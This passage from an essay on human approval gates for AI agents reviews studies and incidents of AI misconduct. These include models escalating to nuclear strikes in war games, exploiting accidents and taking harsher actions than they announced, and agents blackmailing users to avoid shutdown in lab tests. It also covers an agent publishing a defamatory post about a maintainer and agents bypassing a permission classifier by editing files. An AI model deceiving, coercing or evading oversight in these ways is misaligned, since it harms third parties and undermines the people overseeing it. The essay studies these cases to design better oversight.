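Examples also help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that return a probability for each rule without writing any text. With one-sentence rules, one model, Jev 1.14, interrupted 31% of harmless actions. With examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, it interrupted only 5% and detected more of the hazards. The table shows the range of misses for the seven best models, including Jev. Beno's company sells a gate of this kind. Another AI model wrote the test cases, and many were harmless actions designed to look dangerous, so everyday work might cause fewer false alarms.

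A company also has to choose how cautious the classifier should be. In the table, adding Claude Code's second stage lets about 10 more coercive moves through but avoids about 800 false alarms. In the earlier example with S at 90 and L at 10, the manager's review gained the retailer about 20 units per request, so missing 10 more moves would lose it about 200 units. If the delay from each false alarm loses it 2 units, avoiding 800 of them saves 1,600. On these figures, the retailer should accept the extra misses unless each false alarm loses it less than about a quarter of a unit.

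These rates leave out moves that never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of Claude Code's actions that changed something bypassed its classifier, because auto mode allows edits to the project's own files without a check. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. A gate that read only the retailer's outgoing messages would have a similar gap. Without sending the carrier a message, the retailer's agent could remove it from the delivery options at checkout, which would hurt the carrier more than most threats.

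## Do AI agents de-escalate when they are free to?

An approval gate can stop an agent from attacking, but letting the agent de-escalate on its own calms a dispute only if it does so. If the carrier's traffic jumps while the manager is in a meeting, the retailer's agent is free to lend capacity or propose a truce, but it may instead do nothing except send her repeated requests to strike back until she answers. Most of the evidence on whether agents de-escalate when they are free to comes from simulated wars.

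### Twenty-one nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move in public and chose its actual move in private, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

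The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Eight were ways to de-escalate, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from a formal protest to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

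Payne's simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would raise the move by one to three rungs. Only the side that made the move knew that the increase was accidental. It could have said so publicly, but models sometimes exploited the confusion instead. In one game, Gemini planned to benefit from looking more reckless than it was. A contrite player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperates after defecting by accident.

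No model chose any of the eight de-escalatory options. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%. When the models reduced the level of violence, they conceded nothing, and even the reduction could be temporary. In one game Claude opened with a return to the starting line, despite a warning in its briefing of an imminent nuclear attack. Gemini became milder in response, and Claude then escalated step by step and won.

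Deadlines changed the results a lot. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table's win counts exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average score of moves, no deadline | Average score of moves, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
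| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 looked restrained in games without a deadline. In one such game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But it used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Accidents twice turned its less severe choices into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

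The deadline games also had different stories, and some were more alarming. In one, the models were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining permits, where the worst outcome in the briefing was economic and technological decline, so the deadline itself probably mattered. An agent that stays calm in an open-ended test might not do so an hour before a contract expires.

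### What would a gate have stopped?

If the models had needed human approval for every move above the return to the starting line, they would have had to request it for about 93% of their choices. With two players and 329 turns, that is roughly 610 requests, or 15 for each side in each game. A head of state could handle 15 requests in a crisis, but for an agent that makes 30 moves a minute, the same share would mean 28 requests a minute, and the manager would have to decide almost every move herself.

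A well-designed gate would have stopped somewhat fewer, because the first rung above the line is a formal protest, which takes nothing from the other side and would pass the four tests for coercive moves.

An agent that cuts back from sustained bombardment to a border raid is de-escalating, but the raid still harms the other side, so it is less clear whether the gate should require human approval. One solution is to treat approval for a severe move as covering milder moves of the same kind. The agent could then step down freely, but only from a level that a human had already approved.

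The approver also has to see the action the agent will actually take, because its announcement can be misleading. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70% of the time. A manager who read only the agent's messages to the carrier could approve something much milder than what the agent then did.

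Payne's figures give little reason to let agents make threats freely. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and GPT-5.2 made 241 of them. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these threats. We can't tell whether the threats helped without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

### Games that reward winning

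The rules of Payne's game explain much of this. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the rungs, and territory decided the winner. Neither side earned anything from peace. The briefings also discouraged concessions, and one included a warning to each leader that backing down would make allies defect. A person playing to win under those rules would probably have conceded little too. The retailer and the carrier, by contrast, both lose customers while the address service is overloaded.

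But the rules don't fully explain why no model tried the symbolic gesture of restraint. It scored −5 and the return to the starting line scored 0, so the gesture should have lost hardly any more ground. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

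Companies also, in effect, tell their agents to win when they ask for the lowest price or the largest share of a service. A game that rewards winning is a reasonable test of these agents, but a poor one if their manager has also asked them to stay on good terms with the carrier.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, rewarded aggression even more. Touchent told each model that its leadership expects it to "WIN" a board game and that a nuclear launch guarantees victory. The opponent can't retaliate, and the prompt never mentions civilians. In one scenario, the model's side already leads by 55% to 10% in the last round, so it doesn't need to launch. Touchent ran this scenario 30 times for each model and language.

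| Model | Launches, English prompt | Launches, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

Four other models also launched in most runs in both languages. For Claude Sonnet, the language it reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. With the prompt in English, it launched 93% of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. It is hard to call an agent restrained when its decision to launch depends so much on a detail unrelated to the dispute.

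In the examples that Touchent prints, the models that decided against a nuclear strike chose full-scale conventional war instead.

Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Results from games may therefore exaggerate how aggressive models would be when they treat a question as real. A user might also get around such refusals by describing a real dispute to an agent as a game.

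### Advice without a score

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on crisis questions in which there was nothing to win. The models advised a nuclear-armed state in 76 crises and recommended one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

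The models were much milder here than in Payne's games. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended a strike in less than 2% of its answers.

This is better evidence that models can refrain from escalating than that they will concede. A state that holds its position also counts as not escalating, and none of the five options gives anything to the other side. Osgood's GRIT method requires one side to make a first conciliatory move, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

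The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent that is usually restrained therefore still needs human approval to escalate. If the retailer's agent would retaliate in one run out of five on the same facts, it would have an 89% chance of retaliating at least once over ten similar incidents.

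The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. Even so, a company can't assume that an agent that was restrained for the client in a test will be as restrained on the company's behalf.

Jensen and colleagues state that their multiple-choice format doesn't approximate real use. It leaves out private signals, conditional offers and requests for more information. An agent that can't tell a fault from an attack needs that last option most. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions and let the models write their own recommendations, the models often combined the listed options, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. Mixed proposals complicate the asymmetric approval rule.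 If the retailer's agent drafts a message that offers 600 queries today and threatens to publish the late-delivery figures tomorrow, the gate must hold back the threat. It should let the agent send the offer alone if the offer still makes sense without the threat.

Newer versions have since replaced many of the models in these studies, as Payne expected, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. The large effects of deadlines, language and repeated runs are still a reason to test each new model under more than one condition.

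### Asking for restraint

Requiring approval to escalate can't make an agent conciliatory, but the agent's instructions might. The evidence on this builds on a war game that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In each game, eight agents running on the same language model played different countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now old. All the models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

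Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the game with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would make it escalate less. One change lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The others each added a few dozen words to the prompt. Each version ran ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
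|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Write private notes on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write private notes on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Requiring the model to write about how to avoid escalation changed its behavior a lot, while telling it about the dangers had little effect. With the best prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80%. Nuclear actions fell from about six across all ten runs to none, although six is too few to rule out chance.

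The agents still escalated with the de-escalation prompt, but more slowly. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it. Such a prompt can therefore supplement an approval gate but not replace it.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is weak support for that conclusion. They chose it as a hard test because it had less safety training than the models in the original study, but a larger model might react differently to the same wording. They also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Some agents have the opposite problem of conceding too much, and a prompt that favours de-escalation could make that worse.

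### Blackmail in the laboratory

Outside war games, the best-known tests put an agent in an office. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, for example by threatening to expose an affair.

The people and companies in these tests were fictional. *Agentic Misalignment*, the original report, noted that Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. It also found that a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If that pattern is general, test results could understate the problem.

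Later models do much better on the same tests. Claw Times reports that Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its intended character, stories about AI systems that behave well, and examples of difficult advice. In early experiments, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With more of the same training, Claude scored perfectly on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

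A perfect score on a familiar test is limited evidence, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training on artificial scenarios similar to the tests, but according to Claw Times, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar scenarios much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An approval gate for threats wouldn't catch either, because neither involves threatening an opponent.

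### An attack on a software maintainer

In a February 2026 case closer to the retailer's dispute, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request.

The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the post presented invented details as fact. He sees the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it coercive as well as retaliatory. He knew of no earlier case like it.

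Nobody has confirmed that the agent acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and said he hadn't commissioned the post or read it before publication, according to The Decoder. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could by hand, which supports the first explanation, but outsiders can't check the operator's account or see most of the agent's records.

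If the operator's account is true, he had removed the human approval step himself. When the agent told him about comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down", which discouraged retreat even when the agent was free to choose between retreating and attacking. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line had been added.

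Under the asymmetric approval rule, the agent could have withdrawn its code or asked how to meet the project's requirements without consulting anyone. The blog post would have needed approval, because it could do lasting harm to Shambaugh's reputation. The operator might still have approved it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, he only told it to act more professionally, and he kept it running for six days after the attack.

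The agent partly de-escalated. Within the same 59-hour stretch of activity, it published an apology but left the original post online. An agent that is free to de-escalate may do so only partly, and a human reviewing the dispute should check whether the agent has also removed the cause of the harm.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the asymmetric approval rule. The agents in the war games could escalate as freely as they could concede, and requiring approval to escalate might change how they behave. If the retailer's agent has to wait ten minutes for permission to escalate, it may be more likely to propose a truce, which it can do at once, or it might simply wait.

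A direct test would run the same game under four rules: agents need human approval only to escalate, only to de-escalate, for both, or for neither. Both sides would need to gain something from peace, and someone would have to answer approval requests after a realistic delay. The researchers would count concessions and measure how much each side lost.

The most useful comparison would be between requiring approval only to escalate and requiring it both to escalate and to de-escalate. If agents make no more concessions when they are free to than when they need approval, a company could require approval for concessions too and lose little. Payne's models made no concessions in 21 games, so the manager would have had none to review.

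## What does waiting for a human cost?

While the retailer's agent waits for its manager, error messages keep driving customers away from the checkout. That damage stops soon after she answers. But the wait may also be the reason for the attack, because a carrier that knows about it can count on several minutes without retaliation.

### How long can an answer wait?

Deterrence fails if an attacker gains more before the response than it loses afterwards. A simple model shows how long the retailer can wait to respond. Suppose the carrier can either keep cooperating or start an attack, and the retailer's response, once it begins, is permanent.

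- c is what the carrier earns per period while both sides cooperate.
- t is what it earns per period while its attack goes unanswered.
- p is what it earns per period, for ever, once the retailer has answered.
- n is the response delay, counted in periods.
- d is the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit that arrives next period. If d is 0.99, a unit that arrives next period is worth 0.99 now, and one that arrives the period after is worth about 0.98.

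Earning 1 per period for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). The first n payments make up a share of 1 − dⁿ of that total, and all the later ones make up dⁿ. Cooperating is therefore worth c/(1 − d), and attacking is worth (t × (1 − dⁿ) + p × dⁿ)/(1 − d). The attack doesn't pay if:

c ≥ t × (1 − dⁿ) + p × dⁿ

This rearranges to:

dⁿ ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

The numerator is what the carrier gains per period by attacking, and the denominator is how far its income drops when the response comes. As the delay grows, dⁿ shrinks and eventually falls below the fraction, which makes the attack profitable. The table shows the longest delay at which the carrier is still deterred when c is 10 and d is 0.99.

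| t | p | (t − c)/(t − p) | Longest safe delay | The same, if the manager refuses one sound request in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.4 | 91 periods | 80 periods |
| 18 | 8 | 0.8 | 22 periods | 11 periods |

In the second row the carrier gains more by attacking and loses less when the retailer responds, so the retailer has much less time to respond. The last column multiplies dⁿ by 0.9 to account for the human refusing one request in ten. We assume a refusal is final and the carrier then keeps earning t. With the larger temptation, these refusals halve the delay the retailer can allow.

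The length of 22 periods depends on why the carrier is impatient. If it discounts future income by 5% a year, a response from the retailer would still deter it even if that response took four years, so a ten-minute wait hardly matters. But if there is a 1% chance every minute that the two companies permanently stop dealing with each other, a period is one minute, and the retailer has 22 minutes to respond.

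The model also favours the retailer by assuming that its retaliation lasts for ever. If the retaliation instead lasts m minutes, after which both sides go back to cooperating, then, ignoring discounting, the carrier gains n × (t − c) before it starts and loses m × (c − p) during it. After a ten-minute wait, the retaliation has to last about 7 minutes to cancel the carrier's gain in the first row of the table, and 40 minutes in the second. A longer wait therefore requires a longer retaliation, which the manager may be less willing to approve.

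A known end time makes this worse. If the two companies' dealings end at five o'clock, the ten-minute wait and those 40 minutes of retaliation must both fit before then. With the second row's numbers, any attack that starts after 4:10 leaves the attacker better off. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline, which suggests that some agents will respond to this incentive.

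### An experiment on reaction time

The payoffs in the table come from a laboratory experiment in *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), which paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned at a rate of 10 while both cooperated and p while both defected. While only one defected, the defector earned at a rate of t and the other earned nothing.

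In some sessions, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked and saw each other's moves immediately. In others, the researchers divided the minute into eight equal steps, and players learned the other's move only at the end of each step. In a third set, each player made a single choice for the whole minute. The table shows how much of the time the median pair spent in mutual cooperation after 12 games of practice.

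| t | p | (t − c)/(t − p) | Free to react at once | Eight moves | One move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.40 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 0.57 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 0.67 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 0.80 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

The fraction from the delay formula correctly ranks the eight-move results, although the formula assumes an endless game and these games lasted a minute. When players could react at once, the payoffs made little difference. The other player typically followed a defection after about 0.6 seconds, too soon for the defector to earn much. Players also lost little by offering to cooperate, since they could withdraw an unanswered offer a moment later. Of the pairs that started a game without mutual cooperation, 95% reached it, usually within three seconds.

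Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60, using only the payoffs in the second row. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the enforced delay grew. Their model predicts a loss of about 4.2 percentage points for each additional 1% of the game that a player has to wait. With 60 steps, cooperation came close to the level reached when players could react freely, but with two or four steps it never developed.

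These results probably overstate the harm of an approval gate in one respect, because the researchers slowed every move, including offers to cooperate. Under the asymmetric approval rule, the retailer's agent can still de-escalate immediately. But the results probably also understate the harm, because the researchers slowed both players equally. The carrier's agent may not have to wait for approval, so it could escalate at full speed while the retailer's agent waits for permission to retaliate. The experiment didn't test that situation.

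A few players also defected for a moment and switched back before the other player could react, which Friedman and Oprea call "blitzing". In the experiment, each attempt earned a fraction of a cent, and in the example they print, the victim soon retaliated and the blitzing stopped. Blitzing works better against a slow opponent. If approval took ten minutes, the carrier could defect for nine minutes at a time and switch back before the manager had decided whether to punish it.

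### When waiting helps

Unlike the students, who could see exactly what their partner had done, the retailer's agent can observe only traffic. The evidence that would explain the traffic, such as the carrier's error logs, may arrive later.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove that players who learn late what others have done can sustain cooperation by deliberately waiting to respond. In one of their examples, two friends send each other gifts by post. If each friend reacted to whatever had arrived so far, they would often be acting on different information, and one could mistake a justified punishment for an unprovoked attack.

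In the simplest case, news always arrives within K periods. The players then treat the game as K + 1 separate games played in rotation. If news takes up to nine days, they play ten games. The moves on days 1, 11 and 21 belong to the same game, and a player on day 11 responds only to what happened on day 1, which everyone knows by then. Each game works like one without any delay, except that its rounds are ten days apart, so the discount factor falls from d to d¹⁰. The players can still sustain cooperation, but they have to be more patient.

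This agrees with the delay formula. If the punishment is permanent retaliation, each interleaved game requires d^(K+1) ≥ (t − c)/(t − p), the same condition as for a response that takes K + 1 periods. At d = 0.99 and the less favourable payoffs, the players could still cooperate with news up to 21 periods late. The proof shows that waiting can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't show that waiting works better than reacting quickly when the facts are already clear.

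So requiring approval wastes only the part of the wait that brings no new information. If the carrier's logs take five minutes to arrive, a careful agent would have waited for them even if it didn't need approval. If it then has to wait another five minutes for the manager's meeting to end, those five minutes are wasted.

Reacting faster can also be dangerous. In a war game with AI and autonomous weapons, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. It calls the work exploratory, and a single war game can show that such escalation is possible but not how common it would be.

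The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A company could do the same in a dispute by announcing that its agent no longer needs permission to retaliate. Removing this requirement would then be a threat, and should need human approval like any other threat.

### How the United States approves cyber operations

Governments have both loosened and tightened approval rules like this. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, a secret order that President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year, covers operations in other people's computer networks. It requires specific presidential approval for those "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences", which include deaths, serious damage to property and significant retaliation against the United States. News reports often describe it more broadly, as requiring the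 president's approval for every such attack. Including retaliation makes the requirement depend on how the other side will react, which is the hardest to apply of the four tests for coercive moves.

Other operations still required consultation between departments. According to CyberScoop, critics said the process delayed operations needlessly, while supporters valued it as a way to consider all the repercussions of an attack.

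In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) explains that the memorandum reportedly lets the president delegate well-defined powers to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The secretary can then make decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make, though some decisions stay with the president.

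The number of operations seems to have risen sharply. In C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019), an unnamed senior defence official said he could count the operations in eight to ten years under the old process on "less than two fingers". He said there had been many more since the change, but wouldn't say how many.

Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, thought the old figure seemed implausibly low, because Cyber Command, the military's command for computer networks, had long been active against the Islamic State. He suggests that the official may have counted that whole campaign as a single approval. Besides the change in the approval process, the military had adopted a doctrine of constant engagement with its rivals, and in the same month as NSPM-13, Congress made it easier to run clandestine cyber operations. Much of the new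 activity was information gathering and preparation rather than attacks.

Later figures are also hard to interpret because they don't separate attacks from defensive missions, such as helping an ally search its networks for intruders. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025) reports that the command carried out more than 6,000 operations in 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports a 25% rise in 2025.

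The history suggests that a strict approval process can prevent requests as well as delay them, because officials who expect a request to spend months in committee may never make it. Likewise, the retailer's agent or its operators might stop proposing answers that the manager always gets to too late, and her records would then show few delays. But a rise in operations is a benefit only if the additional operations were sound, and the public figures don't show whether they were. Many officials had feared that looser control would provoke retaliation, and one of them later told a reporter that nothing so horrible had happened.

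In 2022 the Biden administration tightened the process a little. Until then, Lin writes, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining itself and without the White House knowing. Afterwards it had to keep the State Department and the White House informed of its reasons. Even this change drew protests, including from Representative Mike Gallagher. According to WisPolitics, he urged Biden to leave NSPM-13 as it was, arguing that its speed made cyber operations a better deterrent against countries such as Russia.

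The effects of a cyber weapon range from barely noticeable to strategic, so Lin thinks the argument over whether the White House or the Pentagon should approve operations misses the point. He would require the president's approval only for the few operations with strategic effects, such as those that could disrupt an opponent's control of its nuclear weapons, and he would publish examples of operations with and without such effects. A company could divide approval of its agent's coercive moves in the same way. The manager would approve irreversible moves herself, and someone easier to reach could approve cutting off access to a server for half an hour.

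The newest American rule is the closest to the asymmetric approval rule. The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) lets vetted companies attack the networks of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. An official from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law.

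A company that finds its operation going beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop at once and report it. The asymmetric approval rule permits stopping but doesn't require it. The departments may also demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Companies can still defend their own networks without approval. In *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, the law firm Wiley reads the written-approval requirement as a sign that the memorandum avoids authorising companies to "hack back" on their own initiative. The first report on how the programme works is due in February 2027, so nobody outside the programme knows yet how long approvals take.

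### Making the wait matter less

A holding action helps most if it reduces what the attacker gains. In the second row of the first table, t is 18 and the retailer's longest safe delay is 22 periods. If a holding action cuts t to 12 while the request is pending, the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the longest safe delay rises to 68 periods. If it cuts t to 10, attacking earns the carrier no more than cooperating, however long the manager takes.

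Whether a step reduces the carrier's gain depends on what the carrier wants. Keeping recent addresses in memory lets the retailer's checkout keep working. If the carrier wanted leverage for next week's talks, this removes most of it. If it simply wanted more queries, it has them anyway, and only a cap by the address service would reduce its gain.

Official rules leave room for such steps. Obama's directive didn't cover defence on a network with its owner's consent, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some fast defences from senior review. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the US Army's Project Griffin, in which AI agents would read data from the army's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. One official worried that the agents could be vulnerable and give attackers another way in.

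A pre-authorised response goes further, because a human approves an escalation before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Obama's directive included one, which it called an Emergency Cyber Action. The secretary of defense could order a defensive cyber operation outside government networks when there was no time to get the president's approval. The conditions were strict:

- It had to be necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or damage with lasting national effects.
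- Ordinary network defence and law enforcement had to be insufficient or too slow.
- It had to be non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences.
- Its size, scope and duration could not exceed what the threat required.
- The president had to receive a report as soon as feasible.

The retailer's manager could write something similar. If the carrier takes more than 800 queries a second for five minutes, the agent may shut it out of the server with its parcel list for up to half an hour, once a day, and must tell her immediately. But a software fault would also meet this condition. By deciding in advance, when she knows least, she gives up the phone call that would have been her best source of information. A better condition would also require evidence that a fault rarely produces, such as a message from the carrier demanding more capacity.

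Two pre-authorised responses can also trigger each other. If the carrier's manager has told her agent to stop collecting parcels whenever it loses access to the list, one fault at two o'clock leads to a lockout and then a halt in deliveries, with no human involved. Because the retailer's agent is limited to one response a day, it must then ask a person before escalating further.

Companies can also shorten the delay by keeping someone on call. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, once holidays are included. Having fewer people leaves gaps, and an attacker can choose to strike during one. If requests take two minutes during office hours and eight hours overnight, the carrier will attack in the evening, so the retailer should use eight hours in the formula rather than the average.

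Several part-time approvers are cheaper. If the agent can reach each of three managers 80% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, it can reach at least one of them 99% of the time. In practice the figure will be lower, because they will all be away on some of the same days, such as public holidays. A refusal from any one of them also has to be final. Suppose each manager independently approves 20% of mistaken requests, like the one in the earlier example who stopped 24 out of 30. An agent that could ask the next manager after each refusal would get 49% of its mistaken requests approved. Approvers who answer quickly may also check requests less carefully.

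Sometimes the manager never answers, so the company has to decide in advance how the agent should treat an unanswered request. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 requests were mistaken and 70 were sound. Suppose the manager misses one in five at random, leaving 6 mistaken and 14 sound requests unanswered. As before, S is the harm from striking back at a carrier that wasn't attacking, and L is the harm from ignoring a real attack.

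| S | L | Loss if silence means "strike" | Loss if silence means "hold back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 540 | 140 |
| 10 | 90 | 60 | 1,260 |

Where ignoring an attack is as harmful as in the second row, a pre-authorised response is safer than letting the agent strike when nobody answers, even though the row seems to call for that. With pre-authorisation, a person has at least decided what the agent may do and how far it may go. Unanswered requests won't be random if anyone can influence them, and an agent that has learned that silence counts as approval has a reason to send its requests when people are unlikely to answer.

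The agent can still act while it waits for approval. After ten minutes without an answer, it can pass the request to the next manager on the list, keep its holding action going and offer the carrier's agent a temporary truce. The request should also expire. Otherwise the manager may come out of her meeting at 4:30 and approve a flood that made sense at 2:05, starting a new dispute with a carrier that fixed its fault at 3:00.

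### How exceptions hollow out the rule

In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in specific circumstances if they couldn't reach him, though for decades Americans heard that only the president could order their use. He had good reason to make this exception, because without it a single Soviet strike on Washington might have left American forces unable to retaliate.

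The exception was much wider in practice than on paper. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, the Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day, so its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, routinely met the condition of being unable to reach the president. Felt had also given similar permission to the commanders below him, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

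An agent's exception can widen in the same way. Suppose the manager allows her agent to retaliate against an apparent attack whenever it can't reach her for ten minutes. If she works eight hours a day, spends three of them in meetings and doesn't answer messages at home, the exception could apply for up to 19 hours a day. The agent would need her approval only during the other five hours, when the carrier would be least likely to attack. Before she approves such an exception, she should work out how often it would apply on a normal day, and forbid the agent to pass the permission on to other agents.

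A broadly worded permission can be as dangerous as one with a loose condition. A plan called Furtherance authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. It applied even if the attack was conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968, President Johnson changed it to a limited response against the appropriate country. The retailer's equivalent would be an agent with permission to "defend the account" by any means against anyone, and that permission should likewise name the target and limit the response.

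Exceptions also tend to stay in force after the people who made them have left. President Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions in place, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and Johnson approved much the same ones in 1964. The government did not officially confirm them to the public until 1998. Ellsberg pointed out that the secrecy defeated their purpose. The Soviet Dead Hand system had the same flaw. A company can avoid it by announcing its pre-authorised responses, but the carrier can then stay just below the threshold that triggers them.

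Withdrawing the permission may not be enough to end an exception. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, President Clinton quietly rolled back the delegation in about 1993 but let the military keep the codes that commanders would need. When the retailer's manager cancels a pre-authorised response, she should also revoke the credential that lets the agent carry it out.

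## Can opponents exploit an agent that may concede but not threaten?

If an opponent knows that an agent may concede on its own but needs human approval to threaten, it can exploit this in three ways. It can make many small demands, each too minor to be worth a dispute. It can stage a false alarm so that the agent pauses unnecessarily. Or it can attack when nobody is available to approve a response.

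### Five hundred small demands

Suppose that asking the manager to approve a response costs the retailer 50, counting her time and the damage done during the wait. The carrier's agent demands something worth 40 to the retailer, such as priority for its queries for a few minutes, and makes trouble if refused. Conceding looks cheaper than asking, so the retailer's agent concedes. The carrier's agent then repeats the demand roughly every three minutes, or about 500 times a day, and the retailer loses about 20,000 a day.

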